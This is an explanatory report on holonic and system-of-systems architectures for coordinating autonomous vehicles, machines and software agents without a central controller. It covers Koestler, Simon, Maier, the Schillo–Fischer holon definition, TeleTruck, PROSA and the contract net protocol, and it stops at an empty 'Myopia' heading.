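# Holonic and system-of-systems architectures for controlling autonomous agents without a central controller

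## What are holons and systems of systems?

A holon is a unit that acts as a whole towards its own parts and as a part of something larger. A system of systems is a set of systems, each with its own operator and purposes, that together do something none of them does alone. Engineers use both ideas to coordinate machines, vehicles, power equipment and software where no single controller directs everything. The writer Arthur Koestler coined "holon" in 1967 in *The Ghost in the Machine*, a book about biology and psychology. The term "system of systems" developed in defence engineering, and its most cited definition dates from 1998.

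*Agent-Based Modeling of Systems of Systems* (Soyez, Morvan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a container port where a fleet of six driverless vehicles carries containers on two quays. On the first quay, two vehicles have coupled into a platoon to carry 40-foot containers, and a third works alone. The other three are serving the second quay when a vehicle in the platoon breaks down.

A central dispatcher could easily replan all six vehicles. With several hundred vehicles, plus cranes and ships, it would have to collect every report, recompute the whole plan and send out new orders while the port kept moving. In Soyez and colleagues' design, the repair starts at the lowest level. The platoon tries to reorganise itself but fails because it has only one working vehicle left. It reports the failure to the next level up, the first quay's fleet, which swaps the lone vehicle into the platoon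 as a replacement. The second quay's plans don't change. If the first quay had found no replacement, the problem would have gone up to the port-wide fleet. This is a worked example of a model, not a field trial, but it has most of the features of a holonic system.

Each vehicle is an agent, meaning a program or machine that senses its surroundings and chooses its own actions. Soyez and colleagues use a fuller definition from the computer scientist Jacques Ferber, in which an agent also has its own resources and objectives and perceives only part of its environment. This partial view makes control hard, because no vehicle sees the whole port. The platoon and the quay fleet are groups that behave as single units, so Koestler's word "holon" fits them.

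### Koestler's holon

Koestler wanted a middle way between treating an organism as a collection of elementary parts and treating it as an indivisible whole. *Free Will in a Hierarchic Context* forms the word "holon" from the Greek *holos*, meaning whole, and the ending *-on*, which suggests a particle or part. *Some general properties of self-regulating open hierarchic order (SOHO)* (Koestler, 1969) applies it to any stable biological or social sub-whole that follows rules or keeps its form, with examples ranging from the organelles of a cell to words, phrases, families and tribes. Every holon has two faces, like the Roman god Janus, after whom Koestler named a later book on the subject, *Janus* (1978).

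A holarchy is a nested arrangement of holons. In Citizendium's summary of Koestler's definition, each holon ranks above its own parts, is subject to control from higher levels, and coordinates with its local surroundings. The platoon in the port is a subholon of the quay fleet, which is its superholon.

Koestler describes every holon as having two opposed tendencies. The self-assertive tendency preserves its individuality as a more or less independent whole, and the integrative tendency makes it work as part of a larger one. Koestler is concerned with the balance between a part and its whole, rather than between neighbours on the same level, and this balance can fail in either direction. An organ, a person or a social group may assert itself at the expense of the whole or take over its functions when the part is under too much stress or the whole grows too weak to control it. Or the whole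 may gain so much power that it erodes the independence of its parts. A quay fleet that hoards vehicles while ships wait at the other quay is too self-assertive. If the port-wide controller must approve every local swap, the vehicles stand idle until it responds, and the port loses the benefit of having quay fleets.

Koestler also separates a holon's fixed rules from its strategies. The rules set out which steps the holon may take, and surrounding conditions guide its choice among them. Signals normally travel one level at a time. A designer can apply this separation of rules and strategies by deciding what the upper level must fix and leaving the rest open.

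Beyond that, the idea is more a vocabulary than a theory. Koestler gives no way to measure the two tendencies or calculate when they balance, so the 1969 propositions can't be used to predict whether a particular holarchy will hold together. A reviewer of *Janus* in The New York Review of Books also criticised the biology, writing that no modern biologist would recognise Koestler's version of Darwinian theory. Factory engineers later adopted the structure without the biology, and computer scientists had to supply a definition exact enough to program.

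### Simon's watchmakers

Koestler relied on an argument by Herbert Simon to argue that nested units are a good way to build things. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep telephoning. Tempus builds each watch without subassemblies, and an unfinished watch falls apart when he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora is interrupted, he loses only the subassembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

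Simon puts numbers on this. Let p be the chance of an interruption while a watchmaker adds one part, and set it at 1%. The chance of adding n parts without interruption is (1 − p)^n. For Tempus that is 0.99^1000, or about 44 completed watches per million attempts. Hora has to complete 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 subassemblies for each watch, but each attempt succeeds with probability 0.99^10, about nine times in ten. Simon then combines three ratios:

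- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly.
- Each interruption costs Tempus about 20 times as much work, 100 parts on average against 5.
- Hora has 111 times as many assemblies to complete.

On average, Tempus takes roughly 3,600 times as long as Hora to make a watch (20,000 × 20 / 111), which Simon rounds to 4,000.

The short cut overstates Hora's advantage by a factor of about two. It counts five parts per attempt, the number lost in an interrupted one, although most of Hora's attempts succeed and use all ten. The exact expected number of part-additions needed for an unbroken run of n is ((1 − p)^−n − 1) / p. By this formula, Tempus needs about 2.3 million additions and Hora about 1,170, a ratio near 2,000 to 1.

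The ratio's dependence on p matters far more than the factor of two. The famous number assumes frequent interruptions, one per 100 additions. With one per 1,000, the same formula gives Hora an advantage of only about 1.5 to 1. At about one in 5,000 the two are equally fast, and with no interruptions Hora is about a tenth slower, because Hora has 1,110 pieces to join and Tempus has 1,000.

Simon did not take the estimate literally either. He called its assumptions unrealistic, but he thought they understated the advantage of subassemblies, since large unstable assemblies would be even harder to complete than the formula implies. He concluded that, of all possible complex forms, the hierarchic ones are those that have had time to evolve, because evolution could build them from stable intermediate pieces.

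This is a good argument for building in stages but a poor one about control, because Simon assumes that a finished subassembly is stable. Hora's subassemblies never break, compete for resources or pass faults to one another. In the port, a finished platoon can break, and the vehicle that repairs it has to leave another job. *Holon Programming Model* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless takes the story to illustrate that systems built from semi-autonomous subsystems are more stable, which is close to what Simon assumed at the start. Simon also uses "hierarchy" for any system that divides into subsystems which divide again, whether or not anyone gives orders. He keeps "formal hierarchy" for arrangements with bosses and subordinates.

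The same paper's second idea, which Simon calls near-decomposability, bears more directly on control. An example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room nearly even out after a few hours, while the rooms still differ from one another. After several days, the whole building is at almost one temperature.

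A table of the heat-flow rates between each pair of cubicles describes this formally. If cubicles in the same room are listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, one per room, and all other entries are smaller than some small bound ε. Simon reports a proof that, in systems of this form, each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only through aggregates in the long run. Here the aggregate is a room's average temperature, which one thermometer can measure once the temperature within the room has evened out.

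Treating a group of parts as a unit is useful when the links between groups are much weaker than the links within them. Suppose two rooms, each divided into two equal cubicles, stand in a row. Heat passes at rate 1 through the partition in each room and at rate 0.01 through the wall between the rooms. Temperature differences within a room then fade about 200 times as fast as the difference between the rooms, so a controller can treat each room as a unit while the slower difference persists. If heat passed through the wall as easily as through the partitions, the fastest and slowest rates would differ only about sixfold, and treating the rooms as units would be of little use even though the layout had not changed.

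This is why the second quay can ignore a breakdown on the first, provided the quays share little. Simon admits that nearly decomposable systems are very rare among all conceivable systems, though common in nature. He gives consumer spending as an exception, because it links strongly to most other parts of an economy and so can't be analysed separately. A single gate that every vehicle must pass through would similarly link the parts of a port. Even in a nearly decomposable system, the parts are independent only for a while, because over longer periods their averages still affect each other.

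### Who decides, and who knows

Factory researchers usually compare holonic control with three alternatives. *Worker-Robot Cooperation and Integration into the Manufacturing Workcell* (Sadik, Urban and Adel, 2024) presents them as stages in a history that starts with a single master controller and its slaves. The table broadly follows that comparison and shows heterarchical control in its pure form.

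| Control structure | Who decides | Who knows what | When the top fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | One master controller | The master has all the information; machines have their orders | The whole control system fails |
| Hierarchical | The top, with each level passing orders to the one below | Reports travel up, commands travel down | Lower controllers wait for instructions that do not come |
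| Heterarchical | Equals, by negotiation | Each unit has local information and whatever its peers send | There is no top to lose |
| Holonic | Holons at several levels, by negotiation within limits from above | Each holon has its own information and shares it with others | Lower holons should carry on, with poorer coordination |

Sadik and colleagues also describe a modified hierarchy, in which mid-level controllers may settle local matters among themselves while the main commands still come from the top. It tolerates faults better than a strict hierarchy but otherwise has the same weaknesses. Their version of heterarchical control is looser than most because an upper layer of equals commands a lower layer. This report uses *heterarchical* to mean that there is no level above the negotiating units, as *The control of myopic behavior in semi-heterarchical production systems* does.

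Choosing between hierarchical and heterarchical control means balancing information against speed. A hierarchy depends on getting broad, timely information to the top, which *A proposed structure for distributed shopfloor control* identifies as the main limit of hierarchies. The same paper lists what a factory loses by going heterarchical, including provably optimal work schedules and a clean central record of what is happening. Units that keep information local react quickly, but they tend towards what is best for themselves. The whole system performs worse because each unit decides on local or short-term information, a problem the literature calls myopia.

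*Hierarchy in distributed shop floor control* (Bongaerts, Monostori and colleagues, 2000) describes holonic control as an attempt to combine the best properties of hierarchical and heterarchical systems, and credits hierarchy with high, predictable performance. Sadik and colleagues call holonic control agile and robust but *less* predictable than the other structures, because its decisions come out of negotiation. Both are descriptions of a design, not measurements, and they disagree about predictability, the property a factory manager would ask about first. How predictable holonic control is probably depends largely on how tightly the upper levels limit the negotiation.

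The last column of the table also needs caution, because a system with no central controller to lose is not necessarily safe. In *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (1998), the engineer Mark Maier compared the Internet, where each router forwards data based on its own estimate of the network's state, with the centrally controlled telephone network. He pointed out that both had proved vulnerable to trouble that spread across the whole network, although the Internet should in principle cope better with damage. Internet engineers had to tune the network carefully to avoid collapse.

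### What makes a system of systems

Maier's main question was whether "system of systems" picks out anything at all. Taken literally, a personal computer qualifies, since its disk drive and processor are systems. Maier therefore proposed two tests, and a system of systems has to pass both:

- **Operational independence.** If someone takes the whole apart, each component can still do useful work for its own customers or operators.
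- **Managerial independence.** The components actually do run for their own purposes, at least in part. Their owners acquire them separately and keep them going whether or not the larger system exists.

A constituent system is a component that can operate on its own and is run by a separate organisation from the other components. An air-defence network is a system of systems if its radars, missile batteries and aircraft all meet both conditions. A single missile is not a system of systems, because its motor and sensor are useless apart.

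Later reference works, such as IEEE's *Systems Of Systems*, commonly list five characteristics. They add geographic distribution, evolutionary development and emergent behaviour, which arises from interactions between the parts and belongs to no single part. The annotation in *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, from the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, credits Maier's 1998 paper with defining five criteria, but the paper bases its definition on two and argues against using geography. An air-defence system under one command poses the same design problem whether it fills one ship or hundreds of square miles. Maier's shorter list is better for questions of control because both items concern who can tell whom what to do.

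Maier argues that a system of systems always costs more than a single-purpose design for the same job, because its components duplicate one another's abilities. Its architect controls little except the interfaces, the standards by which the components communicate, and has to give the components' owners a reason to take part. The MPEG video group, for example, standardised only how equipment decompresses video and deliberately left compression open. Equipment from different firms could then work together, while the firms could still compete on how well they compressed video.

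Maier sorted systems of systems into three types by how much authority the centre has, and Dahmann and Baldwin (2008) added a fourth type, "acknowledged".

- **Directed.** A central manager builds and runs the whole for specific purposes. Constituent systems can operate alone but normally put the central purpose first. Most integrated air-defence networks belong here.
- **Acknowledged.** The whole has its own objectives, manager and funding, while the constituent systems keep theirs. The US Ballistic Missile Defense System is an example.
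- **Collaborative.** Members agree on purposes and cooperate more or less voluntarily. The Internet's standards body cannot force anyone to comply, though large service providers can refuse to carry a misbehaving network's traffic.
- **Virtual.** There is no central authority and no agreed purpose. Maier's examples are national economies and the World Wide Web.

Dahmann and Baldwin needed the extra type because US defence programmes fell between Maier's categories. Someone had a budget and a mandate for the whole programme, as in a directed system of systems, but the individual systems kept their autonomy, as in a collaborative one. Their description of "virtual" as collaboration among systems that don't know about each other is less convincing, because people who run web sites know about other web sites. In Maier's account, the Web is virtual because it lacks an agreed purpose.

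The types differ in authority, but they don't determine the control structure, because an authority can delegate decisions. A military command, for example, may fuse all its radar data and assign every weapon centrally, or let each weapon act alone under fixed rules of engagement. *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems* (Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues, 2025) pairs hierarchical control with directed and acknowledged systems, and heterarchical control with collaborative and virtual ones, which is fine as a rule of thumb.

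Misclassifying a system of systems does real damage, because the operator of a directed system can require a component to act against its own interest, at least to an extent, and this is unlikely to work in a collaborative system. Maier cites the International Space Station in 1998 as a warning. Different national agencies were building its components, so management was partly independent, but operation was not, because the station could not stay in orbit without one Russian component. The overall organisation had limited means of ensuring that this component arrived.

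### Nesting and ownership

Ashfaq and colleagues combine the two ideas by modelling each constituent system as a holon. When several join, the combination is itself a holon and can join something larger. Maier cites the engineer Eberhardt Rechtin's design rule that complex systems develop much faster when they have stable intermediate forms. This is almost word for word Simon's conclusion, although Maier traces it to the construction of buildings. Maier expects designers to create these stable forms, which Simon took as given. Each form has to support itself technically, economically and politically, and the whole system should survive the loss of a component. Air-defence designers, for example, plan fallbacks all the way down to one gunner with binoculars.

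Nesting is essential to a holarchy, and independent ownership or management is essential to a system of systems. A system can have one without the other. Soyez and colleagues call the port's vehicle fleet a system of systems and credit each quay fleet with managerial independence because it decides for itself how to carry out the missions it receives. This is delegation, whereas Maier uses the term for components that have purposes of their own, which a vehicle fleet under a single port operator does not obviously have. The fleet is therefore clearly a holarchy but only doubtfully a system of systems in Maier's sense. The port would clearly qualify if the system also included shipping lines and an independent crane company, each with other business to look after. Conversely, a few rival haulage firms that share traffic data form a system of systems with no levels between the firms and the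 whole.

When two vehicles couple to form a platoon, they become subholons of it, but Soyez and colleagues no longer count them as constituent systems because they have lost part of their independence.

The difference matters for control when an action would help the larger unit but hurt the smaller one. Ashfaq and colleagues want to make systems of systems easier to program, but they avoid fully central software control because it can conflict with the independence of the constituent systems. A port operator can order one of its own vehicles to drop a job and join the platoon, but if the only spare vehicle belongs to a shipping line, the operator has to ask for it and probably pay.

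## How can a group of agents act as one agent?

A ship that needs a container moved should be able to send a platoon one request and get one answer, as if the platoon were a single vehicle. This requires one member to receive the request and the others to have already agreed to do their share. *Structures generated in a multi-agent system performing information fusion* (Paggi, Lara and Soriano, 2025) describes one such arrangement, the head–body holon, as the most widespread structure. The head handles all communication with outsiders and coordinates the members, and the body does everything else.

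### A definition exact enough to program

Schillo and Fischer (2004), in *A Taxonomy of Autonomy in Multiagent Organisation*, define holons recursively, building larger ones out of smaller ones:

- A single agent a is an atomic holon, written ({a}, {a}, ∅). It is its own head and its own only member, and the empty set ∅ means that it has no commitments to other members.
- A larger holon is a triple, (Head, Subholons, C). Subholons is a non-empty set of holons. Head is a non-empty subset of them, the members that represent the holon and coordinate the work inside it. C is the set of commitments that every member accepts on joining.

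The members outside Head form the body. C binds the head and body together. The agents agree on C while the system is running, so they can form a holon for a single job and dissolve it afterwards, or keep it for a series of jobs. In ordinary object-oriented programming, by contrast, the programmer writes the relationships between modules into the code beforehand.

Suppose the fleet on the port's first quay consists of a dispatching program d, a lone vehicle v3, and a platoon p made up of vehicles v1 and v2. With v1 leading the platoon and d leading the fleet q, the definition gives:

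p = ({v1}, {v1, v2}, Cp)

q = ({d}, {d, p, v3}, Cq)

Cp might require v2 to match v1's speed and require both vehicles to refuse other jobs until they put the container down. Cq might require p and v3 to accept transport jobs from d and report when they finish.

A ship's agent asks q to move a 40-foot container. The request goes to d, because d is the head of q. The dispatcher checks its records and finds that p can carry the container and v3 cannot, so d passes the job to v1, the head of p. Then v1 plans the approach and sends v2 its speed and spacing, and the two vehicles move the container together. Afterwards, v1 reports to d, and d reports to the ship's agent. The ship's agent doesn't need to know that p exists, and d never has to contact v2. If v3 later replaces v2 in the platoon, the ship's agent can keep using the same address.

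The triple is still in use. In *Holonic Learning*, Esmaeili, Ghorrati and Matson (2024) apply it to networked devices that train a machine-learning model together. They fix the groups in advance, so their experiments don't test whether agents can form good holons themselves.

### Several heads and overlapping membership

A holon can have more than one head. If v1 and v2 are both heads of the platoon, d can send the job to either, and the vehicle that receives it coordinates the work and delivers the result.

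A holon can also belong to several larger ones. *Holonic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gerber, Siekmann and Vierke, 1999) describes a car-factory scheduler in which each car under assembly heads a holon of the workstations that will work on it, and one workstation can belong to many of these holons. Schillo and Fischer allow this as long as the commitments don't contradict each other. A crane can serve both quay fleets if it commits its mornings to one and its afternoons to the other, but not if it commits the same hour to both. The crane has to check for such conflicts itself, because each fleet's head may know only its own fleet's commitments.

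Two agents can each head a holon that includes the other. For example, a crane and a truck might agree that the crane represents them both when a customer wants a ship unloaded, and that the truck represents them both when a customer wants an inland delivery. But if neither may move without the other's permission, both will wait forever. Schillo and Fischer assume that agents avoid conflicting commitments and keep the ones they make. They give no procedure for detecting conflicts and do not cover sanctions for broken commitments.

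### What members agree to

Most of a holon's design is in C. One choice is how members get each other to do things, and Schillo and Fischer list four mechanisms:

- **Payment.** One agent pays another, and both regard the exchange as roughly equal in value.
- **Gift exchange.** An agent deliberately departs from the market price in the hope of a return favour later. The idea comes from the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu. Whether the favour comes back shows both agents where their relationship stands, but the giver takes a risk, and each agent has to keep track of its relationships.
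- **Authority.** One agent assigns work to another, which has agreed at some point to accept such orders.
- **Voting.** A group of equals chooses one of its members.

Agents can use any of the four mechanisms to delegate either a task or representation. Schillo and Fischer call delegating representation "social delegation". A delegated task ends with a result, such as a container in the right place. Representation can last much longer, and the representative can commit the members to work they would not have chosen. For example, if d accepts night work for the fleet, v3 may have to drive at night. A group may therefore want one mechanism for choosing its head and another for sharing out jobs.

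Schillo and Fischer follow the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi in treating autonomy as several separate freedoms. An agent loses each one by depending on others in a particular way. For example, a truck might be free to leave its holon at any time but have no say in its route while it stays. The table lists the main choices and what a member can lose under each.

| Design choice | Options | What a member can lose |
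|---|---|---|
| Assigning tasks | Payment, gifts, authority or voting | Under authority, the freedom to take or refuse a job without permission |
| Number of heads | All members, some or one | For body members, the right to represent themselves; with a single head, often their own planning too |
| Goal of the holon | One task, one type of product or everything the members can make | The freedom to do the same kind of job with outsiders |
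| Sharing income | Case-by-case negotiation, fixed shares or a salary | Under a salary, influence over its own income |
| Admission and expulsion | Consensus or a single vote, among all members, some of them or only the heads | Control over its own membership, since one vote may be enough to expel it |
| Dissolving the holon | After one task, on a veto, after payment or notice, or never | The freedom to leave |

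Agents that combine to do a job none of them could do alone must depend on one another's skills and resources. If they merge completely, they lose even the ability to process information separately.

These choices also limit how holons can be nested. Suppose a platoon's members may leave at any moment, but the platoon has promised the quay fleet that it will never leave. If both vehicles drive off, the platoon no longer exists and can't keep its promise. Schillo and Fischer conclude that an inner holon must not give its members more autonomy than the outer holon gives the inner one. The rule covers goals, permissions, planning and leaving, but not income or representation. For notice periods, it means that a group can't safely promise more notice than its members have promised it.

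Hahn, Fley and Schillo count more than 19,000 possible forms of organisation from eight such choices in *Optimisation of Multiagent Organsiation for Robustness*. They also summarise simulations of a few forms, based on case studies of transport firms. The loosest is the virtual enterprise, in which every member is a head and members trade work for payments or gifts. In a group, which is tighter, a single head assigns tasks by authority, and members receive a fixed income and may not join other holons. The tightest is the corporation, whose members merge into one agent.

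Every form needed fewer messages than a plain market, where agents make a separate deal for each task, and left fewer tasks unassigned. Forms that relied more on authority generally did better, but the differences between forms were small compared with their lead over the market. When customers began ordering different combinations of tasks, the looser forms adapted faster. Hahn and colleagues conclude that no form is best in every situation. The results suggest that central authority is most useful when the work stays the same, but they come from a simulated market and don't show how real haulage firms would fare.

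### From loose federation to full merger

Gerber and colleagues describe a range of ways to form a holon. At one end is a federation, whose members cooperate but keep all their autonomy, so the holon is little more than a designer's name for the group. At the other end, the members terminate and a new agent takes over their combined abilities. Combining different agents' beliefs and goals can be computationally intractable, and an agent can't join two such holons unless the system copies it. Gerber and colleagues prefer a moderated group, in which the members remain separate agents but give up some autonomy to a head. The head can be a new agent created for the role or a member chosen by prior arrangement or election. Its powers can range from passing on messages to giving orders, allocating resources and removing members.

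They also prove that any group of agents can be described mathematically as one agent. In their model, an agent has a current state and a rule that turns this state and its latest perceptions into an action and a new state. Merging several agents combines their states into one list, and does the same for their perceptions and actions, while each entry still follows its old rule. The result meets the definition of a single agent, and the whole system behaves exactly as it did before. The order of merging makes no difference. Merging two identical agents doesn't reduce them to one, since two trucks, for example, can do more than one.

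This proof shows only that a designer may describe any group of agents as one agent. It doesn't show that the group can coordinate, because each agent carries on as before and the construction doesn't require them to communicate. It would work equally well for two trucks from rival firms that had never exchanged a message. Paggi and colleagues therefore read too much into the proof when they conclude that holon formation is always possible, assuming that all the agents can communicate and collaborate.

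The combined description also grows very quickly with the number of agents. If each vehicle has ten possible states, a fleet of 20 has 10^20 possible states. That is too many for a head to consider one by one, so in practice it has to work from a summary.

Gerber and colleagues set stricter conditions for working systems than Schillo and Fischer did five years later. Subholons must have the same software architecture as their superholon, share at least one of its goals, and have no goals that contradict its goals. The superholon also controls their communication with outsiders and each other, whereas under Schillo and Fischer's definition, C determines which outside contacts a member keeps.

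Using the same structure at every level makes merging easier to define, though Gerber and colleagues conceded that the requirement might be too restrictive. The requirement suits a fleet with one owner but would be a serious obstacle in a system of systems, because a shipping line is unlikely to rewrite its software and give up control of its communications just to lend the port a vehicle.

In Gerber and colleagues' software, the head of a holon needs an agent's consent to add it but not to remove it. Members may also choose to leave.

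### TeleTruck

Gerber and colleagues' main case study is TeleTruck, a fleet-scheduling system that the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence developed with a haulage company in the late 1990s. An earlier program treated each truck as one agent, which didn't match how hauliers work, because trucks meet and exchange trailers, leave containers with customers and sometimes take on a second driver. In *TeleTruck*, Bürckert, Fischer and Vierke describe how they instead gave every driver, truck, trailer, chassis and container its own agent.

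A transport job needs driving time, a motor, a chassis and loading space. A driver supplies only driving time, a truck tractor only a motor, and a semi-trailer a chassis and loading space, so the three together have everything the job needs. A truck with built-in loading space needs only a driver.

In TeleTruck, the head of each vehicle is a piece of software called a Plan'n'Execute Unit, which has no physical resources of its own. The truck supplies the motor but isn't the head, because the company can replace it, like any other physical part, partway through a plan. The unit assembles the vehicle, plans the route, represents the vehicle to other agents and exchanges parts when necessary. The vehicles and idle parts form a larger holon headed by a company agent, which communicates with the human dispatcher.

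When an order arrives, the company agent announces it to all the planning units and collects bids. One planning unit is always idle, with no parts and no plan, ready to build a new vehicle. Bürckert and colleagues give an example with three bidders:

1. The first planning unit heads a complete vehicle. It asks the parts for the resources it needs and, if they are sufficient, calculates a price.
2. The second heads a vehicle with room for a trailer. It tries to plan the job with its existing parts, and looks for an idle trailer only if they are not enough.
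3. The idle unit asks an idle truck and an idle trailer for loading space. The trailer has no motor, so it asks the same truck for help. The truck finds a driver and prices the job both with and without the trailer.

The truck and driver cost less without the trailer, so the idle unit bids with that combination. If it wins, the planning unit, truck and driver merge into a vehicle holon, and the system creates a new idle unit. When the vehicle finishes its plan, the parts separate and its planning unit terminates.

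The planning unit doesn't need all the information about the parts. If a driver always uses the same truck, for example, the driver and truck agents can keep track of that themselves.

Vehicles can also change components after they have formed. TeleTruck improves its schedule in rounds. In each round, vehicles first trade orders and then offer to exchange components. A half-empty large truck might change places with a smaller one whose plan needs more room. The vehicles then trade orders again, and the company agent checks whether the new combination has improved the schedule.

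TeleTruck shows in detail how agents can form and reorganise holons, but gives little evidence that this approach schedules trucks better than other methods. An earlier version had matched conventional algorithms on simplified benchmark problems. TeleTruck was still a prototype without an intensive field trial, and Bürckert and colleagues wrote that its optimisation needed more work to compete with experienced dispatchers' plans. Gerber and colleagues wrote that ordinary agents could have done the same job as their car-factory scheduler, where the holonic principle was more an aid to structure than a necessity.

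### What nesting costs

A head saves outsiders from dealing with every member, but the next level up may need some of the details that the head leaves out. In *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, Horling and Lesser (2005) explain that agents can overwhelm the agent at the top if they send all their raw data upwards, but may lose something important if they send summaries.

Suppose two trucks each have room for another 15 tonnes. If their head reports 30 tonnes of free capacity, the company might accept a 25-tonne machine that neither truck can carry. If the head instead reports the largest single space, 15 tonnes, the company might turn away the second of two 12-tonne loads, even though each truck could carry one. Unlike the temperature in Simon's rooms, free space doesn't even out across trucks, so whether a summary is adequate depends on what the customer wants to send. TeleTruck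 avoids much of this problem by asking each planning unit to price each order, but this requires a new round of messages for every order.

Each level also adds delay. If each head has ten members, either vehicles or lower-level heads, a port with 1,000 vehicles needs 111 heads on three levels. A vehicle's report goes up through all three levels, and the reply has to come back down. With only two members per head, there would be about ten levels. A single head for all 1,000 vehicles would remove the intermediate steps but would have to handle every report itself. Horling and Lesser describe the same trade-off between tall structures, which respond slowly, and flat ones, which can overload their agents.

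Some systems reduce the delay by adding direct links across the hierarchy. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) treats control and information flow as separate dimensions of design. Two quay fleets could therefore exchange traffic data directly while taking orders only from the port.

An overloaded head can also copy itself and give the copy some of its work. This needs spare computing capacity, and results may have to travel one step further.

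If a holon's only head fails, outsiders lose contact with the group even though its members may still be working. The members can choose another head, but Horling and Lesser point out that restoring the information the old one held may take considerable effort. A new fleet dispatcher, for instance, would need to know what the old one had promised each ship.

In one test from the simulations that Hahn and colleagues summarise, 5% of the agents dropped out. Organised groups lost fewer tasks than the market because they could recover work from missing agents. The more hierarchical forms were especially good at this, except for the corporation, probably because its members had merged into one agent, leaving no other agent to take over. The test is weaker evidence about how a group copes with losing its head, because most agents in a hierarchical group are ordinary members and random failures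 would mostly affect them.

Schillo and Fischer address overload and single points of failure by having several heads. If every member is a head, outsiders can still reach the group when one fails, and no single agent has to handle all the messages. But the heads have to coordinate. Two dispatchers could both see that v3 is free and promise it to different ships at the same moment. They could prevent this by checking with each other before every promise, but that takes time, and the number of pairs that may need to communicate rises from one with two heads to 45 with ten.

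The heads could instead divide the work by type, with one handling imports and the other exports. That would remove most of the checking if each also had its own vehicles, but import vehicles might then stand idle while exports waited. If the import head failed, the export head would need an up-to-date record of the failed head's promises before taking over.

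## How do agents divide work without a central scheduler?

A central scheduler decides which machine does each job and when. Without one, the agents have to decide this among themselves. They can invite bids for each job, trade using prices, leave information where other agents will find it, or repeatedly average numbers with their neighbours. Before choosing a method, a designer has to decide what each agent represents.

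### PROSA

The best-known answer for factories is PROSA, the Product-Resource-Order-Staff Architecture, which Van Brussel, Wyns and colleagues presented in *Reference architecture for holonic manufacturing systems* (1998). *Evolution of holonic control architectures towards Industry 4.0* (Cardin, Derigent and Trentesaux, 2018) calls it the most cited architecture in the field, with over 1,700 citations by late 2017. PROSA has three basic kinds of holon and an optional fourth.

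*Design of Holonic Manufacturing Systems* (Van Brussel and Valckenaers, 2017) applies PROSA to a heat-treatment plant, where baskets of metal parts travel automatically between furnaces, washing stations and cooling beds. A basket of steel gears might arrive for hardening and then tempering, a second heating that makes hardened steel less brittle.

- **Resource holon.** Each furnace, together with its control software, is a resource holon. It keeps a diary of bookings, decides their order, and can calculate when a proposed job would finish.
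- **Product holon.** This holds the recipe for a type of product. For the gears, it lists the permitted next steps, the temperatures and the longest allowable wait between hardening and tempering.
- **Order holon.** Each job has its own, in this case one for the basket of gears. It keeps track of the basket, looks for a route through the plant and books the machines.
- **Staff holon.** This optional holon gives the others expert advice, such as a timetable from a conventional scheduling program.

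The names "product holon" and "order holon" can be misleading, because the first represents a type of work and the second represents one instance of it. When Van Brussel and Valckenaers extended the design to robots and other fields, they renamed them "activity type" and "activity instance".

The staff holon's timetable is only advice. Order holons try to follow it, but they depart from it if it becomes unworkable or they find a significantly better plan. Monostori, Valckenaers and colleagues (2015), in *Cooperative control in production and logistics*, describe how a system can give this advice more weight. The order holons spend part of their search on routes that match the timetable and prefer those routes if they perform about as well as expected. The machines give priority to jobs that keep to the timetable. Orders therefore have strong reasons to follow the timetable, but they can still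 find machines if the staff holon fails. ADACOR, a later architecture, has supervisor holons whose schedules the other holons normally follow.

PROSA doesn't specify how the holons reach their decisions. Monostori and colleagues call this "unfinished business" and regard it as a drawback of making the architecture general enough to fit many factories. In the first implementations, each order holon steered its part from one machine to the next. Van Brussel and Valckenaers compare this to cars on a road where nothing coordinates the traffic as a whole.

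### The contract net

Smith (1980), in *The Contract Net Protocol*, proposed that computers share out tasks in the way that firms put work out to tender. For the basket of gears, the procedure would go like this:

1. **Announcement.** The order holon, acting as manager, sends the furnaces a brief description of the job, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must contain, and a deadline.
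2. **Bids.** Each furnace checks whether it meets the conditions and compares the job with others on offer. If it wants the job, it sends a bid, which might give its earliest finishing time.
3. **Award.** The manager ranks the bids and awards the contract to the best bidder. If a satisfactory bid arrives early, the manager can accept it without waiting for the deadline.
4. **Execution.** The chosen furnace, now the contractor, does the work. The manager monitors it and deals with the result.

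The roles last only as long as the contract. A contractor can split its task, announce the pieces and become the manager for those.

The agent announcing a task and the agents bidding on it both choose whom to work with, and they can use different criteria. Smith simulated a vehicle-tracking network in which computers without sensors needed data from sensor stations. Each station ranked the computers' announcements by distance, to reduce communication problems, and sent its bid to the nearest computer just before that computer's deadline. The computer then picked a set of bidders whose sensors were well spread across its area.

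With ten furnaces, one job can take 21 messages: ten announcements, ten bids and an award. If only three furnaces meet the conditions, only those three bid and the total falls to 14, which is why Smith put the conditions in the announcement. A manager that already knows which furnaces are suitable can send the announcement only to them. Late bids do little harm, since at worst the manager makes a poorer choice.

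Chirn and McFarlane (2000), in *A Holonic Component-Based Approach to Reconfigurable Manufacturing Control Architecture*, built this kind of bidding into a robot assembly cell with four pieces of equipment and two kinds of product. If a part's plan named one machine, the part's software sent a request to that machine and waited for it to accept. If the plan named several, the software requested bids from all of them, and if it named none, the software broadcast the request to every machine. Separate groups developed the machine software and the product software, and the two worked together when the researchers combined them. This is good evidence that such a system is easy to assemble and change. Chirn and McFarlane did not measure whether the cell made more products than it would have under conventional control.

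Industry still uses the idea. VDI/VDE's *Language for I4.0 components* (2020), a German technical rule, sets out automated tendering between factory components, including those owned by different companies. VDI/VDE intend the resulting agreements to be legally binding.

When tenders overlap in a contract net, an agent can overcommit or leave capacity unused. Suppose a furnace agent has one free slot and two order agents have announced jobs that need it. If the furnace agent bids for both jobs, it may win both and have to back out of one. If it bids for only one and loses, the slot may stay empty even though the other order agent would have taken it.

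### Myopia

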